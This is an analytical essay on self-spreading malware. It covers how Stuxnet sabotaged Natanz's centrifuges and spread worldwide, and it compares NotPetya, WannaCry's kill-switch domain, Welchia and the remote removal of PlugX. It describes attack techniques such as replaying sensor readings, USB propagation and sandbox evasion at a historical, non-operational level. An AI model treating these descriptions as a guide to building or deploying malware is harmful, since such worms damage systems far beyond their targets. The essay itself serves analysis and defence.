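Stuxnet next recorded the readings from the plant's sensors and valves once a second for 21 seconds. It replayed this recording in a loop throughout the attack, both to the control-room screens and to the PLC's own program. That program kept running, but it responded to false readings, and its commands no longer reached the valves.

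In each of the six cascades, Stuxnet closed the valves of 110 of the 164 centrifuges. It closed all of them in the two stages at either end of the cascade, where gas normally leaves, and none in stage 10, where gas enters. In the other stages, it chose partly at random which centrifuges to shut off. Gas kept flowing in but could not get out, so the pressure rose in the centrifuges that were still open.

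As a safeguard, each stage at Natanz had an exhaust valve that a separate device opened when the pressure rose too high. Langner believes, though he is not certain, that the worm changed the calibration of the pressure sensors so that these devices read any pressure as normal and kept the valves shut.

The program moved to the next stage when the pressure near the gas inlet reached more than five times its expected value, or when one of several time limits ran out, the longest about two hours. It then opened most of a second set of valves for about three minutes, blocked further changes for seven minutes, and went back to waiting. In an attack that lasted two hours, the staff would have seen the same 21 seconds of readings about 350 times.

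McDonald and colleagues thought that five times the normal pressure could do significant damage and might even turn the gas solid. Langner argues that the operators tried to avoid that, since solid uranium in hundreds of centrifuges would have led Iran's engineers to the cause. He thinks they wanted the rotors to wear out and break later. The pressure limit in the code gives him some support, because a program meant only to destroy the centrifuges could have left the valves closed. But the limit was not a cautious one, and nobody outside the plant knows whether the program ever ran there or what happened if it did.

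Symantec at first thought the valve code in the 1.x versions was an unfinished second attack. Langner argued in early 2011 that the code's few errors would probably not have stopped it from running. The discovery of version 0.5 showed that the valve attack was older than the speed attack and had once been complete. By 2013 Langner also considered the valve code inactive in the later versions.

It is unclear why the operators abandoned this attack. McDonald and colleagues suggest that it had not fully met their goals. It was also easy to disrupt by accident, since it depended on the exact arrangement of the cascades, and Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in each one. The speed attack would still have worked after such a change, as long as a PLC had 33 of the right drives running at the right speed.

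### Operators, carriers and insiders

The operators chose Natanz as the target and decided how to attack it before releasing the worm. They also had to test the attack, and Langner concludes that this required a working cascade of IR-1 centrifuges filled with real uranium hexafluoride, because empty centrifuges respond differently to changes in pressure and speed. Once released, the worm identified PLCs, counted the days and started each attack without further orders.

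People still had to move it. Version 0.5 could spread only in Step 7 projects, which somebody had to carry on a removable drive or send to a colleague. The 1.x versions could also infect computers without Siemens software. Langner takes this as a sign that the operators had lost their direct access to people who worked on the PLCs, or that other companies had installed the motor drives. Either is possible, but the operators might also have wanted to reach more of the plant, or other nuclear sites they did not know about.

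Each copy of Stuxnet kept a dated list of the computers it had passed through. Symantec used these lists to trace the 1.x infections it could study back to ten starting points in five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. The operators infected one organisation in June 2009 and again in March and May 2010. On another occasion, the worm infected a computer only 12 hours after the operators built that version. If the clocks on the infected computer and the one used to build the worm were right, the operators could get it there very quickly.

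Langner thinks contractors then unknowingly carried the worm into Natanz. Their security was poorer than the plant's, but they were allowed to bring in their laptops and USB sticks. Albright and colleagues thought it equally possible that the plant's staff brought it in from infected personal computers. Either route required only that an employee or contractor do their normal work.

Journalists reported in 2019 and again in 2024 that an intelligence service had recruited an insider to get the program into Natanz. This is plausible, particularly for version 0.5, which had few ways to spread. But the code cannot confirm it, because the worm's lists identify computers and not the people who used them. The reports rely on people's accounts, which outsiders cannot check as they can check an analysis of the code. An insider in 2007 or 2008 also would not explain how the later versions got in, since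 these seem to have first infected companies outside the plant.

The operators may have needed an insider to supply information, regardless of who carried the worm in. An analysis quoted in the Iran Times claims that "only an insider could have obtained so much detail" about the plant. The valve attack required detailed knowledge of Natanz, down to the labels on its valves. Symantec suggests that an earlier version of Stuxnet, or some other program, may have stolen the design documents instead.

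The operators could also communicate with some of the infected computers. When a machine running version 1.x was online, it contacted one of two servers, in Malaysia and Denmark, whose addresses looked like those of football websites. It sent its name, its internet address and whether it had Step 7 or WinCC. The server could send back any program for the machine to run. Symantec saw no such program, but it only began monitoring this traffic in July 2010, more than a year after the first 1.x infections.

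Updates could also reach computers that had no connection to the servers. Infected computers on a local network passed newer versions to one another, as they did with Conficker's variant C, and a computer could update itself from an infected Step 7 project. An update could therefore reach a laptop behind the air gap the same way the original worm did, but only when somebody happened to carry it there, so the operators could not use such updates to time an attack.

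They lost this limited control in August 2010, when Iran's national telecommunications provider blocked the servers. The copies already in place could carry on without the servers. McDonald and colleagues write that version 0.5 was "designed to be autonomous". The plan that version 1.x carried was also designed that way.

### How many centrifuges broke

The best-known estimate of the damage comes from Albright and colleagues, who concluded from the IAEA's inspection reports that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, presumably because they had broken. Natanz had 8,692 centrifuges installed in November 2009. By February 2010, Iran had disconnected 1,804 of them, in 11 of module A26's 18 cascades.

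Officials close to the IAEA said that up to 10 per cent of the centrifuges could fail in a normal year. For a plant of this size, that would be roughly 220 every three months, so losing 1,000 in about that time was exceptional even for Natanz.

The timing is consistent with Stuxnet having caused a drop in enrichment. In June 2009, when the first 1.x version appeared, 12 cascades in module A26 were enriching uranium. The number fell to ten in August and six in November. The versions from March and April 2010 came too late to have caused the drop, though they account for most of the infections that Symantec traced.

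In their December 2010 assessment, Albright and colleagues wrote only that Stuxnet could have broken the centrifuges. The centrifuges in module A26 might instead have failed because Iran made or assembled them badly, although it would then be odd that they ran for so long first. The neighbouring module, A24, showed no obvious damage. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted that software had caused problems in "a limited number of our centrifuges", but he did not name Stuxnet or give a figure.

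Two months later the institute published an update, which Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011) summarised as saying that Stuxnet "is believed to have destroyed" about 1,000 of 9,000 centrifuges. This is firmer than the December wording, but the number is still based on centrifuges that Iran removed. Langner had written in early 2011 that the inspectors' cameras could not show whether the objects leaving the plant were centrifuges. Nobody has published evidence from the plant showing which PLCs had the worm or why any particular centrifuge broke.

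The evidence that Stuxnet seriously harmed Iran's enrichment programme as a whole is weaker. Albright and colleagues reported that Natanz produced enriched uranium considerably faster between November 2009 and February 2010, when the centrifuges were failing, and that it kept up the higher rate. They thought this increase might have hidden some of the damage, because production was still far below the machines' theoretical capacity. But Iran had lowered the speed of its centrifuges before Stuxnet, and Langner thinks it had also reduced their gas pressure, so low output is not good evidence of sabotage.

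Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, called the evidence of Stuxnet's impact "circumstantial and inconclusive". She concluded that the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed and might even have benefited Iran overall. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* reports that she found many claims of success but little verifiable evidence.

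Figures published by the Cato Institute also show that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. Stuxnet therefore did not cripple the programme, but the figures cannot show how much Iran would have produced without the worm. Jon Lindsay of the University of Toronto, whom the institute quotes, thought that Stuxnet at best slowed enrichment temporarily.

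Langner estimated that Stuxnet set the programme back by two years, which is hard to reconcile with the production figures. He also notes that Iran was running about 4,000 centrifuges in the summer of 2010 and had another 5,000 in stock. If Stuxnet did break 1,000, Iran had enough spares to replace them all, so the loss might have mattered little.

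## Why did Stuxnet spread beyond its target?

Stuxnet's operators wanted to sabotage one plant, but by 29 September 2010 the worm had infected about 100,000 computers. Falliere and colleagues at Symantec counted them from traffic to the worm's two servers. About 60 per cent were in Iran, and the infected computers had internet addresses from more than 155 countries.

The count leaves out computers that could not reach the internet. It probably also understates Iran's share, because Iran blocked the servers in August and its new infections then stopped appearing in the figures. *Stuxnet* (2014), a study by the Russian security company Kaspersky, puts the total at hundreds of thousands but does not explain the figure.

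### The list inside each copy

Each copy of Stuxnet carried a dated list naming the computers on its path and their networks. Symantec's O Murchu explains in Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Patient Zero Attack Targets Revealed* that each new copy inherited the list and added the computer it had infected to the end, so the entries were in order.

Researchers could combine these lists into a family tree of infections. Suppose one recovered file lists computers A, B and C, and another lists A, B and D. Then A infected B, and B infected both C and D. From 3,280 files, Falliere and colleagues reconstructed about 12,000 infections on networks with 1,800 different names. All of them traced back to the ten starting points in five organisations, dated from June 2009 to May 2010.

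The tree covers only about an eighth as many computers as Symantec counted through the servers, and it omits any branch from which nobody recovered a file. Symantec had few files from the June 2009 version, so the tree understates how far that version spread. Most branches show each computer infecting only one other. Falliere and colleagues thought the worm's built-in limits partly explained this, but the missing files were probably a bigger reason.

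The lists do not record how a copy travelled, either. At one organisation, three computers each started a separate chain on 11 May 2010, and Falliere and colleagues inferred that somebody had plugged the same USB stick into all three. But two of the entries are only 17 seconds apart, which is very little time to move a stick between computers, unless the computers' clocks were set differently.

### From a contractor to a steelmaker

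Kaspersky used the network names in more than 2,000 files to identify the five organisations. Four were industrial automation companies: Foolad Technic, Behpajooh, Neda and Control-Gostar Jahed. The fifth was probably Kalaye Electric, which developed Iran's IR-1 centrifuge, though it may have been Kala Naft, an Iranian company with a similar name.

The widest spread began at Behpajooh, in Isfahan, where the worm infected a computer on 23 March 2010. The computer's network address changed six days later, so it may have been a laptop that somebody carried around. On 24 April the worm moved from Behpajooh's network to one that most likely belonged to Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker. Mobarakeh had an enormous number of computers and links to dozens of other companies, and within two or three months the worm had infected thousands of systems. By July it had reached companies in Russia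 and Belarus.

The March 2010 version accounts for 69 per cent of the infections in Symantec's tree. The April version was almost identical but spread much less. It had less time, since its first known infection came less than two months before VirusBlokAda reported the worm on 17 June, while the March version had almost three months. But time does not explain everything, because the operators had already infected Behpajooh in June 2009 and that infection hardly spread. In the files Kaspersky collected, the worm also never left Neda or Control-Gostar Jahed, which it had entered in July 2009.

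Chance therefore seems to have mattered a great deal. The operators could choose which company to infect first, but they could not have known from their code whether the worm would stay there or reach a large steelmaker a month later.

### The limits on spread

Stuxnet spread through local networks, removable drives and Step 7 projects. Unlike Conficker, it did not search the internet for victims. The operators restricted how it used USB sticks. The worm deleted its files from a stick after the stick had infected three computers, and it copied itself to a new stick only if the infection was less than 21 days old. It also stopped using the flaw in Windows' printing service after May 2011, and it would not infect any more computers after 24 June 2012.

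The cap of three infections applied to each USB stick, so it did not limit the outbreak as a whole. Suppose every infected computer passes the worm to one stick, and every stick infects three new computers. After ten rounds, more than 88,000 computers have the worm. Most sticks would infect fewer than three, but the number of infections still grows if each infected computer infects more than one other on average. The cap also did not apply to local networks, where one infected computer could attack many others directly.

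The 21-day limit had a similar weakness. Each newly infected computer presumably started its own 21-day period, so the worm could keep spreading as long as it found new computers. It reached the steelmaker's network 32 days after the first infection at Behpajooh.

The stop date was too far off to keep the worm local. When the March 2010 version infected its first computer, it had 27 months left to spread.

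Limiting how many steps the worm could spread from the first computer would have contained it better. Each copy already carried the list of earlier infections, so it could have counted the entries and stopped spreading after, say, five. But the operators did not know how many computers the worm would have to pass through to reach the plant, and a copy that stopped too early would have been useless.

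### Reaching Natanz or staying contained

Version 0.5 was much more contained than later versions because it spread through Step 7 projects, which mostly pass between engineers who work with Siemens controllers. McDonald and colleagues found that version 0.5 was programmed to stop spreading on 4 July 2009. The operators had built the first 1.x version 12 days earlier, on 22 June.

The 1.x versions did not need Siemens software to spread, but they started from a USB stick in different ways. The 2009 version relied partly on a trick that made the stick's menu show two "Open" commands, one of which started the worm. The 2010 versions used the shortcut flaw to run as soon as somebody viewed the stick's contents.

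According to iTnews' *Stuxnet dissected*, the 2009 version did not spread well enough to meet all of its creators' goals, and the security industry noticed the worm only after they changed how it spread. They have never stated their goals, but the change suggests they were not satisfied with how far the first version had spread.

Stuxnet's creators needed the worm to reach a laptop that engineers connected to the plant's controllers, but they could not know which other computers or USB sticks those engineers would use. Suppose each infected computer has a one in 1,000 chance of passing the worm to such a laptop. With ten infected computers, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 per cent. With 1,000 it is 63 per cent, and with 3,000 it is 95 per cent. The real odds are unknown, but if they were similarly low, the worm would probably have reached a laptop only by infecting many computers,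 most of them unconnected with the plant.

The operators made the worm more likely to reach Natanz by first infecting companies that probably did business there. But such companies also have other customers, and their staff could carry the worm to them just as easily.

Falliere and colleagues thought the operators might have accepted infections elsewhere in order to reach the plant. They also thought the first attack was probably complete by the time anyone found the worm. If so, the worm's wide spread exposed the operation too late to prevent the sabotage.

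### Was the escape a programming error?

Unnamed American officials gave a different explanation to Sanger (2012) for his New York Times article *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*. Sanger reported that the worm was never supposed to leave Natanz. The officials said an error in a new version had let it spread to an engineer's computer while that computer was connected to the centrifuges. When the engineer later left the plant and connected the computer to the internet, the worm did not detect that it was outside the plant.

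One official told President Obama that the Israelis might have modified the program, but Sanger wrote that it was unclear who had introduced the error. In WGBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012), Sanger said that he and his colleagues "had it backward" when they originally assumed that intelligence officials had released the worm outside the plant to get it inside.

Langner considered Sanger's reporting sound overall but wrote that the claim that Stuxnet escaped because of a software bug "makes little sense". He suspected that one of Sanger's sources wanted to blame someone else for an unforeseen side effect of the design.

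The infection lists support Langner on where the outbreak began. Grooten (2014), in *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets*, reports O Murchu's conclusion that all of the infections originated outside the plant. This alone does not rule out an escape, because if a contractor carried a copy into Natanz and an engineer carried it out again, its list would still begin with the contractor. The path that Kaspersky traced is stronger evidence, because it shows that the largest known outbreak went from Behpajooh's network to the steelmaker's. The worm therefore did not have to escape from Natanz to spread around the world. A separate leak from the plant remains possible, since the lists cannot show a branch of infections from which nobody recovered a file.

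The officials' chronology is also doubtful. In their account, Obama decided in the summer of 2010 to continue the attacks, and within a week a newer version brought down almost 1,000 centrifuges. But according to the inspectors' figures, a loss of about that size happened in late 2009 or early 2010, and the latest version that researchers have recovered dates from April 2010. McDonald and colleagues write that there are other versions nobody has recovered, so there could have been a later one.

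The known versions show little sign of the supposed error. The spreading rules that Falliere and colleagues describe include dates, counts and checks on the computer's software, but don't test whether the computer belonged to the plant. A copy on a laptop would therefore spread the same way in another company's office as at Natanz. Kaspersky also attributes the wide spread to "certain errors or design flaws", but does not identify a specific mistake.

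The officials may still have been describing a real change. The 2010 versions spread more easily than the earlier ones, and Joe Biden, then vice-president, reportedly said of the Israelis, "They went too far." A deliberate change that one partner regretted or had not agreed to would explain that remark better than a coding error would.

Some objections to Sanger's account go too far. In *Another Stuxnet Post*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2012) quotes Larry Constantine, who had helped design part of Siemens' Step 7 tools. Constantine argued that a PLC could not have infected the engineer's computer, because the code on the PLC did not include the rest of the worm. He was right about the PLC, but the computer could have been infected by a USB stick or a project folder at the plant. Constantine also claimed that Stuxnet was never widespread and infected only closely connected groups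 of computers. When a reader objected that this did not explain the many infections in Indonesia and India, Constantine replied that he might have some details wrong.

### Infections without sabotage

According to Sanger, Obama's advisers hedged when he asked whether the worm could do damage outside the plant. The main protection was the target check, which let the speed attack run only where the worm found the right controller, drives and motor speeds. Stuxnet had nothing to sabotage on a computer that never connected to a Siemens controller.

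The infections still did some harm, because owners had to remove the worm and its operators could have sent it other programs. Langner also notes that nobody knows how many controllers had the worm, even at Natanz, so we cannot tell how often the target check kept the sabotage code from running.

### NotPetya

NotPetya, a worm released in June 2017, had no comparable target check. The American and British governments attributed it to the Russian military and said its target was Ukraine. The operators broke into the company behind M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many businesses used to file Ukrainian taxes, and sent out the worm as an update to the program.

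Once inside a company, NotPetya spread over the internal network using two Windows flaws that Microsoft had patched that March. It also stole passwords from the memory of infected computers, which let it enter patched machines. Its payload encrypted files and the index that Windows needs to find them on the disk. A message demanded a ransom, but paying could not recover the data because the code on the screen was random and the operators could not use it to work out a key.

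Like Stuxnet, NotPetya reached other countries through business connections. Multinational companies had offices in Ukraine that used M.E.Doc, and their internal networks connected those offices to the rest of the world. Unlike Stuxnet's payload, NotPetya's ran on the computers it reached regardless of their country or owner.

The operators could have made the worm more selective. ESET, a Slovak security company, found that they had added code to M.E.Doc that collected the official registration number of each Ukrainian business using it. They could therefore identify the organisations they had entered, but they did not use this information to restrict the worm's payload.

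Maersk, the Danish shipping company, had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, and put its losses at up to $300 million. FedEx reported a cost of about $400 million, mainly at its European subsidiary TNT. Merck, the American drug company, claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers. Tom Bossert, the White House's homeland security adviser at the time, later estimated the worldwide damage at more than $10 billion. That is a rough official estimate, but the three companies' figures alone total about $2 billion.

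## Can a worm be stopped or recalled after release?

Stuxnet was programmed to stop infecting computers after a set date, but its operators had to choose that date before they knew where the worm would spread. Anyone who wants to stop a worm sooner has to deal with its copies without a list of the infected machines, and there are four main ways to try.

| Way to stop a worm | What it requires | What it leaves behind |
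|---|---|---|
| A condition in the program, such as a stop date | The operator must write it before release, and it must work | The vulnerability, and any altered copies that lack the condition |
| Control of an address the worm contacts | Each machine must be able to reach the address | Machines that are offline or behind a block |
| A patch | Somebody must install it on every machine | Copies that arrived before the patch |
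| A second program sent after the worm | The program needs its own way into each machine | Extra traffic, and another program to stop |

These methods can overlap. The WannaCry worm of 2017 was written to stop if a particular internet address responded. Its operators did not own the address, so an outsider was able to register it and trigger this stop.

### The domain in WannaCry

WannaCry began to spread on 12 May 2017. It entered Windows machines through a flaw in file sharing that Microsoft had patched two months earlier, encrypted their files and demanded $300 in Bitcoin. Its victims included much of Britain's National Health Service.

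Marcus Hutchins, a UK security researcher who wrote as MalwareTech, published his account the next day in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (MalwareTech, 2017). He came home from lunch at about 2:30 pm, more than five hours after the worm began spreading, and ran a copy on a test machine. It tried to contact an unregistered domain, which Hutchins registered and pointed at a sinkhole to count the infected machines. He had done the same with several thousand other malware domains in the past year.

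Hutchins did not know that registering the domain had stopped WannaCry. Each copy of the worm tried to connect to the domain when it started. If the connection succeeded, the copy quit. Otherwise, it encrypted the machine's files and attacked other machines. That evening a colleague who had read the code told Hutchins that registering the domain had set off the encryption. Hutchins ran the worm again and nothing happened. He then blocked the connection on his test machine, and the worm encrypted his files. If the worm had been written to quit when the connection failed and attack when it succeeded, his routine precaution of registering the domain would have started the damage.

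Registering the domain did not recall the worm. Files already encrypted stayed encrypted. Copies checked the domain only when they started, so those already running could keep attacking other machines for up to 24 hours. The flaw also remained open, so WannaCry kept entering unpatched machines, where each new copy found the domain and quit.

Kryptos Logic, Hutchins's employer, estimated in *WannaCry* (2017) that the domain had prevented 14 to 16 million infections and reinfections in two weeks. The sinkhole recorded only about 727,000 addresses, but some sent thousands of requests a day, presumably because many machines shared them. The estimate depends on guesses about how often people restart their computers, and the company's figures for the hours before the domain's registration also vary. It wrote in the article that the payload had disrupted a few hundred thousand systems, but told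 a US House committee that one to two million had been affected.

### Machines that could not reach the domain

A machine was protected only if the worm could connect to the domain. Some companies and internet providers may have put their own users at greater risk by blocking the domain because it was linked to malware. SANS Internet Storm Center advised administrators not to block it and to make sure machines could reach it without a proxy, a server that relays web traffic. If they could not arrange that, they could set up a server on their own network to answer in its place.

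The sinkhole also had to stay online. During the first days, other people used botnets, including Mirai, to flood it with traffic. If they had knocked it offline, the check would have failed again everywhere and new copies would have started encrypting files again. According to the Observer-Reporter, French police also seized two of the researchers' servers because they believed the servers were helping to spread the worm. The researchers later moved the domain to Cloudflare, which had far more capacity.

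### Why WannaCry checked the domain

WannaCry's developers have never explained the check. They may have wanted a kill switch in case something went wrong. Hutchins thought it more likely that they were trying to detect a sandbox, an isolated system in which researchers run suspicious programs. Some sandboxes answer every request for a web address, even if the address does not exist. A reply from an unregistered domain is therefore a sign that the program is running in a sandbox, and the program can be written to quit before researchers see what it does. Mackenzie also favours this explanation in *WannaCry Aftershock*, a study for the security company Sophos.

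The choice of an unregistered domain supports the sandbox-test explanation. A sandbox test needs an unregistered domain, but using one for a kill switch means that anyone who finds the domain in the code can register it and trigger the switch. Careless authors might still have built a kill switch that way, and the code would look the same. If it was a sandbox test, their mistake was using one fixed name. Another malicious program, Necurs, tries five random names and quits only if all five lead to the same address, so researchers have no single name to register.

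### Copies without the check

Hutchins warned that someone could remove the check and release the worm again. Two altered versions appeared on 14 May. One looked for a different domain, which Suiche (2017) registered the same day. He reported that this stopped about 10,000 machines in 76 countries from spreading it. The other had no working check, but the archive holding its encryption program was damaged, so it could spread without encrypting anything. Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) announced the registration of a further domain on 15 May.

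That damaged version lasted longest. In the last three months of 2018, Sophos blocked 5.1 million attempts to put WannaCry on its customers' machines. Mackenzie found 12,481 different files among them and obtained 2,725, which accounted for almost 98 per cent of the attempts. All 2,725 bypassed the check and had a damaged archive. The most common was the file that researchers had found two days after the outbreak, while the original appeared only 40 times.

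The people who altered WannaCry probably did not plan this result. A copy without the check could spread on any network, and a copy that encrypted nothing gave owners no reason to look for it. The damaged versions protected some machines by accident, because the original worm skips any machine that already has a version of WannaCry. Mackenzie warned against relying on this, since such machines have usually gone years without patches and are open to much worse attacks.

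But the original had not disappeared. Jamie Hankins, who worked on the domain with Hutchins, said it had prevented about 60 million encryptions in June 2019 alone. This figure must be a count of checks, not machines, because an infected machine contacts the domain each time it restarts. The figure is compatible with Sophos's 40 sightings, since a copy that reaches the domain quits before it can attack a Sophos customer. The domain therefore has to stay online for as long as the infected machines are in use.

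Patching is more lasting but does not remove a worm already on a machine. Mackenzie points out that a machine infected before its owner installed the patch will keep attacking others. Somebody also has to clean the machine, and the Conficker Working Group found that the owners of infected machines are often the people least likely to do it.

### Welchia, a worm that removed another worm

In August 2003, about a week after Blaster appeared, somebody released a worm that tried to do both jobs without asking the machines' owners. Security companies called it Welchia or Nachi. It entered through the same Windows flaw as Blaster, deleted Blaster, downloaded and installed Microsoft's patch, and restarted the computer. Bekker (2003), in *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster*, called it "what appears to be a misguided attempt to do good".

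Welchia looked for machines by sending each address a ping, a short message used to check whether a computer is there. Its copies sent so many pings that they clogged networks. ITWeb relayed reports from Symantec that staff at some large companies could not reach critical systems. Patrick Evans, a Symantec manager, said the worm was stopping administrators from cleaning up after Blaster. Rowe (2003) wrote in *Re*, a message to other universities' security staff, that the pings had "effectively stopped all traffic" at Oakland University, where there had also been a power cut.

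Welchia also installed the patch improperly, according to Microsoft's *Virus alert about the Nachi worm*. A computer could therefore appear patched without having the patch installed as Microsoft intended. UC Davis' *Campus Identifies "Nachi" (aka "Welchia") Internet Worm* listed random restarts among the symptoms and said that the worm put a file-transfer server on each machine.

The argument for a counter-worm is that it reaches people who ignore warnings, without needing a list of them. This is a real advantage, since Conficker was still on nearly a million machines after six years. A counter-worm could also spread about as fast as the original worm.

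But a counter-worm would start later. If both worms grow at the same rate, the counter-worm stays behind by however long it took to write, and against something like Slammer it would arrive when almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. It might not get in at all if it relied on the same flaw as the first worm, because the first worm could close that flaw after using it, as Conficker did.

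The traffic from a counter-worm is also hard to avoid. If 500,000 machines are vulnerable and the counter-worm searches the internet at random, only about one address in 8,600 belongs to a machine it can repair. Once it has repaired nine-tenths of them, the figure is one in 86,000, so the last machines take the most searching. Networks whose administrators installed the patch on time still carry some of this traffic.

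Welchia's author at least gave the worm an end date. But unlike Reaper's author, Welchia's did not have permission from the machines' operators and could not have known what an unplanned restart would interrupt.

### PlugX after its operators left

PlugX is a program for controlling other people's computers and stealing their files. Groups linked to the Chinese state have used it since at least 2008. In 2020 one of them, which researchers call Mustang Panda, released a version that spread on USB sticks.

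On an infected USB stick, the PlugX worm hides the owner's files in a new folder and leaves a shortcut with the drive's name. When somebody clicks the shortcut, a window opens showing the files, so nothing seems wrong, and the worm copies itself to the computer. It then checks every 30 seconds for other USB drives to infect. It also copies certain files from the computer to a hidden folder on the stick, probably to carry documents out across an air gap. Stuxnet had crossed an air gap in the other direction, carrying instructions into a plant.

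The worm soon spread far beyond its likely targets. Szappanos, in *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road*, traced one variant from Papua New Guinea in August 2022 to Ghana, about 10,000 miles away, in January 2023, and also reported infections in Mongolia, Zimbabwe and Nigeria. Each infected machine with an internet connection contacted a fixed address for commands. SecurityWeek reports that the French security company Sekoia thinks the worm's operators abandoned the server at that address because the worm had spread to more machines than they could manage.

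In September 2023 Sekoia took over the address for $7. Its researchers expected a few thousand infected machines, according to The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries*, but they received about 1,000 requests a second. *Unplugging PlugX*, a security conference talk by Aimé and Meslay (2024), reports that more than 2.5 million addresses made contact over the next six months, with 90,000 to 100,000 on any one day.

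The daily figure better indicates the botnet's size because, as with Conficker, many machines change address often, and PlugX doesn't assign infected machines an identifying number. SecurityWeek also reports that the worm was still infecting 20,000 machines a day on average, or about 3.6 million in six months. That is well above the number of addresses Sekoia saw, so the rate probably includes repeat infections or is too high.

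Sekoia could have sent these machines any command, because PlugX, unlike Conficker, did not check for its operators' signature and accepted commands from whoever held the address. This was useful to Sekoia, but a criminal could have bought the same address for $7 and used the machines again.

### How to remove PlugX from a distance

Aimé and Meslay found two ways to clean a machine. The first was a command already in PlugX that made it delete itself. The operators could have sent this command to every machine that made contact before they gave up the server. Either they did not send it or the worm came back afterwards from USB sticks. Sekoia could trigger the deletion with a single reply to a machine's request, and the same reply worked for every machine. But the command did not clean infected USB sticks.

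The second method sent the machine a program that removed the worm and cleaned any infected USB stick plugged in at the time. The program deleted the worm's files, including the documents the worm had collected, and moved the owner's files back to their original locations. Aimé and Meslay called this "very intrusive" because it rearranged the contents of somebody's drive.

Neither method could reach an offline computer or an unplugged USB stick. The cleaning program also did not stay on the computer, so if the owner later plugged in an infected stick and clicked the shortcut, the worm would infect the computer again. Aimé and Meslay concluded that the way PlugX spread made it "nearly unstoppable".

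### The French and American removals

Sekoia let each country's police and computer emergency team decide whether to send the commands that would clean the machines there. The Paris prosecutor's office began the French operation on 18 July 2024, and within days the operation had helped about 100 victims in six European countries, according to The Hacker News (2024).

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*, 34 countries asked for records of infected addresses, 22 were interested in cleaning machines and ten took part in the campaign. The campaign mostly used the simpler self-delete command. By late December, Sekoia's server had sent 59,475 removal messages to 5,539 addresses. That is about 11 messages per address, possibly because machines caught the worm again or several shared an address.

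The 5,539 addresses equal only about 6 per cent of the number that used to contact the server in a day. Sekoia explained that the most infected countries, which included Nigeria, India, Iran and Indonesia, had not asked for disinfection, and that some of the others had selected only certain networks.

In the United States, the FBI got the first of nine warrants on 28 August 2024, and the last expired on 3 January 2025. An agent described the procedure in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure*. When an infected machine contacted the server, which French police now controlled, the server would request the machine's IP address and, if the address was American, send the self-delete command. Later in January 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware* announced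 that the operation had removed PlugX from about 4,258 American "computers and networks".

The FBI had seen at least 45,000 American addresses contact the server since September 2023. A reader commenting on *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (Schneier, 2025) pointed out the gap between this figure and the 4,258 computers cleaned. The share of infected machines that the operation cleaned is unknown, because nobody knows how many American machines had the worm when it began. The 45,000 figure is not an estimate of that number, since it counts every address a machine used over 15 months.

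### Changing computers without asking their owners

The main legal objection is that the computers' owners never agreed. The American Act under which a jury convicted Morris makes it a crime to intentionally damage a computer without authorisation, and it defines damage as any impairment of "data, a program, a system, or information". Read literally, this could cover a company that deletes even malware from a stranger's computer, so Sekoia had good reason to leave the decision to governments.

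The FBI asked a judge for warrants. A rule of federal criminal procedure lets one magistrate approve remote searches of damaged computers in five or more judicial districts, so the agents did not need a separate warrant for each. Under the warrants, deleting the hackers' tool counted as seizing it. The FBI could also collect addresses and other technical details, but not the contents of anyone's files.

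A warrant from an American court does not determine what may be done to a computer abroad. The agent wrote that the command would affect only machines in the United States, but a footnote in the same affidavit says that an address reveals a computer's location only "within limits". Somebody in one country may connect through another, for instance by satellite. To reduce this problem, Sekoia asked each government for a list of networks that it could safely clean. The lists made mistakes less likely but left out some infected machines.

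Owners also had no chance to refuse, because the FBI asked to delay telling them. The agent argued that publicity would let the hackers change the malware and do more damage. That argument is weak for an operation that began in late August 2024, because Sekoia had described its takeover of the server in April and the French authorities had announced their own removals in July. Afterwards the FBI published a notice and asked internet providers to send one to their customers, but an owner whose provider did not do so might never have learned of the search.

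Another objection is that a remote command might break something. The FBI said it had tested the self-delete command and found that it did not affect legitimate files or functions. No test can cover every computer, but the command removed only what PlugX had installed. Welchia had done much more, installing a patch and forcing a restart. Because the FBI was cautious, it also did nothing to prevent another infection, and the Justice Department advised owners to use antivirus software and install updates.

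The authorities could have kept the address out of criminals' hands without touching anyone's computer, as the researchers did with WannaCry's domain. But PlugX did not quit when it reached Sekoia's server, so it would have gone on infecting USB sticks. Sekoia also warned that anyone able to intercept a machine's traffic could still have sent it commands.

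## Were these worms agents or only programs?

PlugX kept infecting USB sticks after its operators had abandoned their server, but a timer that turns on the heating also works with nobody present. Whether a worm is an agent depends on how "agent" is defined. In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, Franklin and Graesser (1996) compared ten definitions, found no general agreement, and proposed their own.

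### Franklin and Graesser's definition

Under their definition, an autonomous agent is part of an environment that it senses and acts on over time. It pursues its own agenda, and its actions affect what it senses later.

The last condition and the words "over time" exclude most programs. A payroll program takes in data and produces output, but its output does not normally affect its later input. It also runs once and then stops until somebody calls it again. A spell checker run on a finished document fails for the same reasons, but one that corrects mistakes as the user types might pass.

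A thermostat meets Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent, because it senses the temperature, switches the heating on or off, and so changes the temperature it will sense next. They accepted this result. They admitted that their definition covered too many things to be useful by itself, and suggested adding properties such as the ability to learn or to move between machines. They also held that a system is an agent only in relation to an environment, so a robot whose only sense is sight is not an agent in the dark.

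Franklin and Graesser divided agents into biological, robotic and computational agents, and computational agents into software agents and artificial-life agents. They made computer viruses one of three classes of software agent, along with programs for particular tasks and programs for entertainment. They did not argue for including viruses, and they did not mention worms, which fit the definition better than some viruses do. *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (Spafford, 1994) describes simple viruses that run only briefly, when somebody starts the program they have infected. These viruses are much like the payroll program, while a worm runs by itself.

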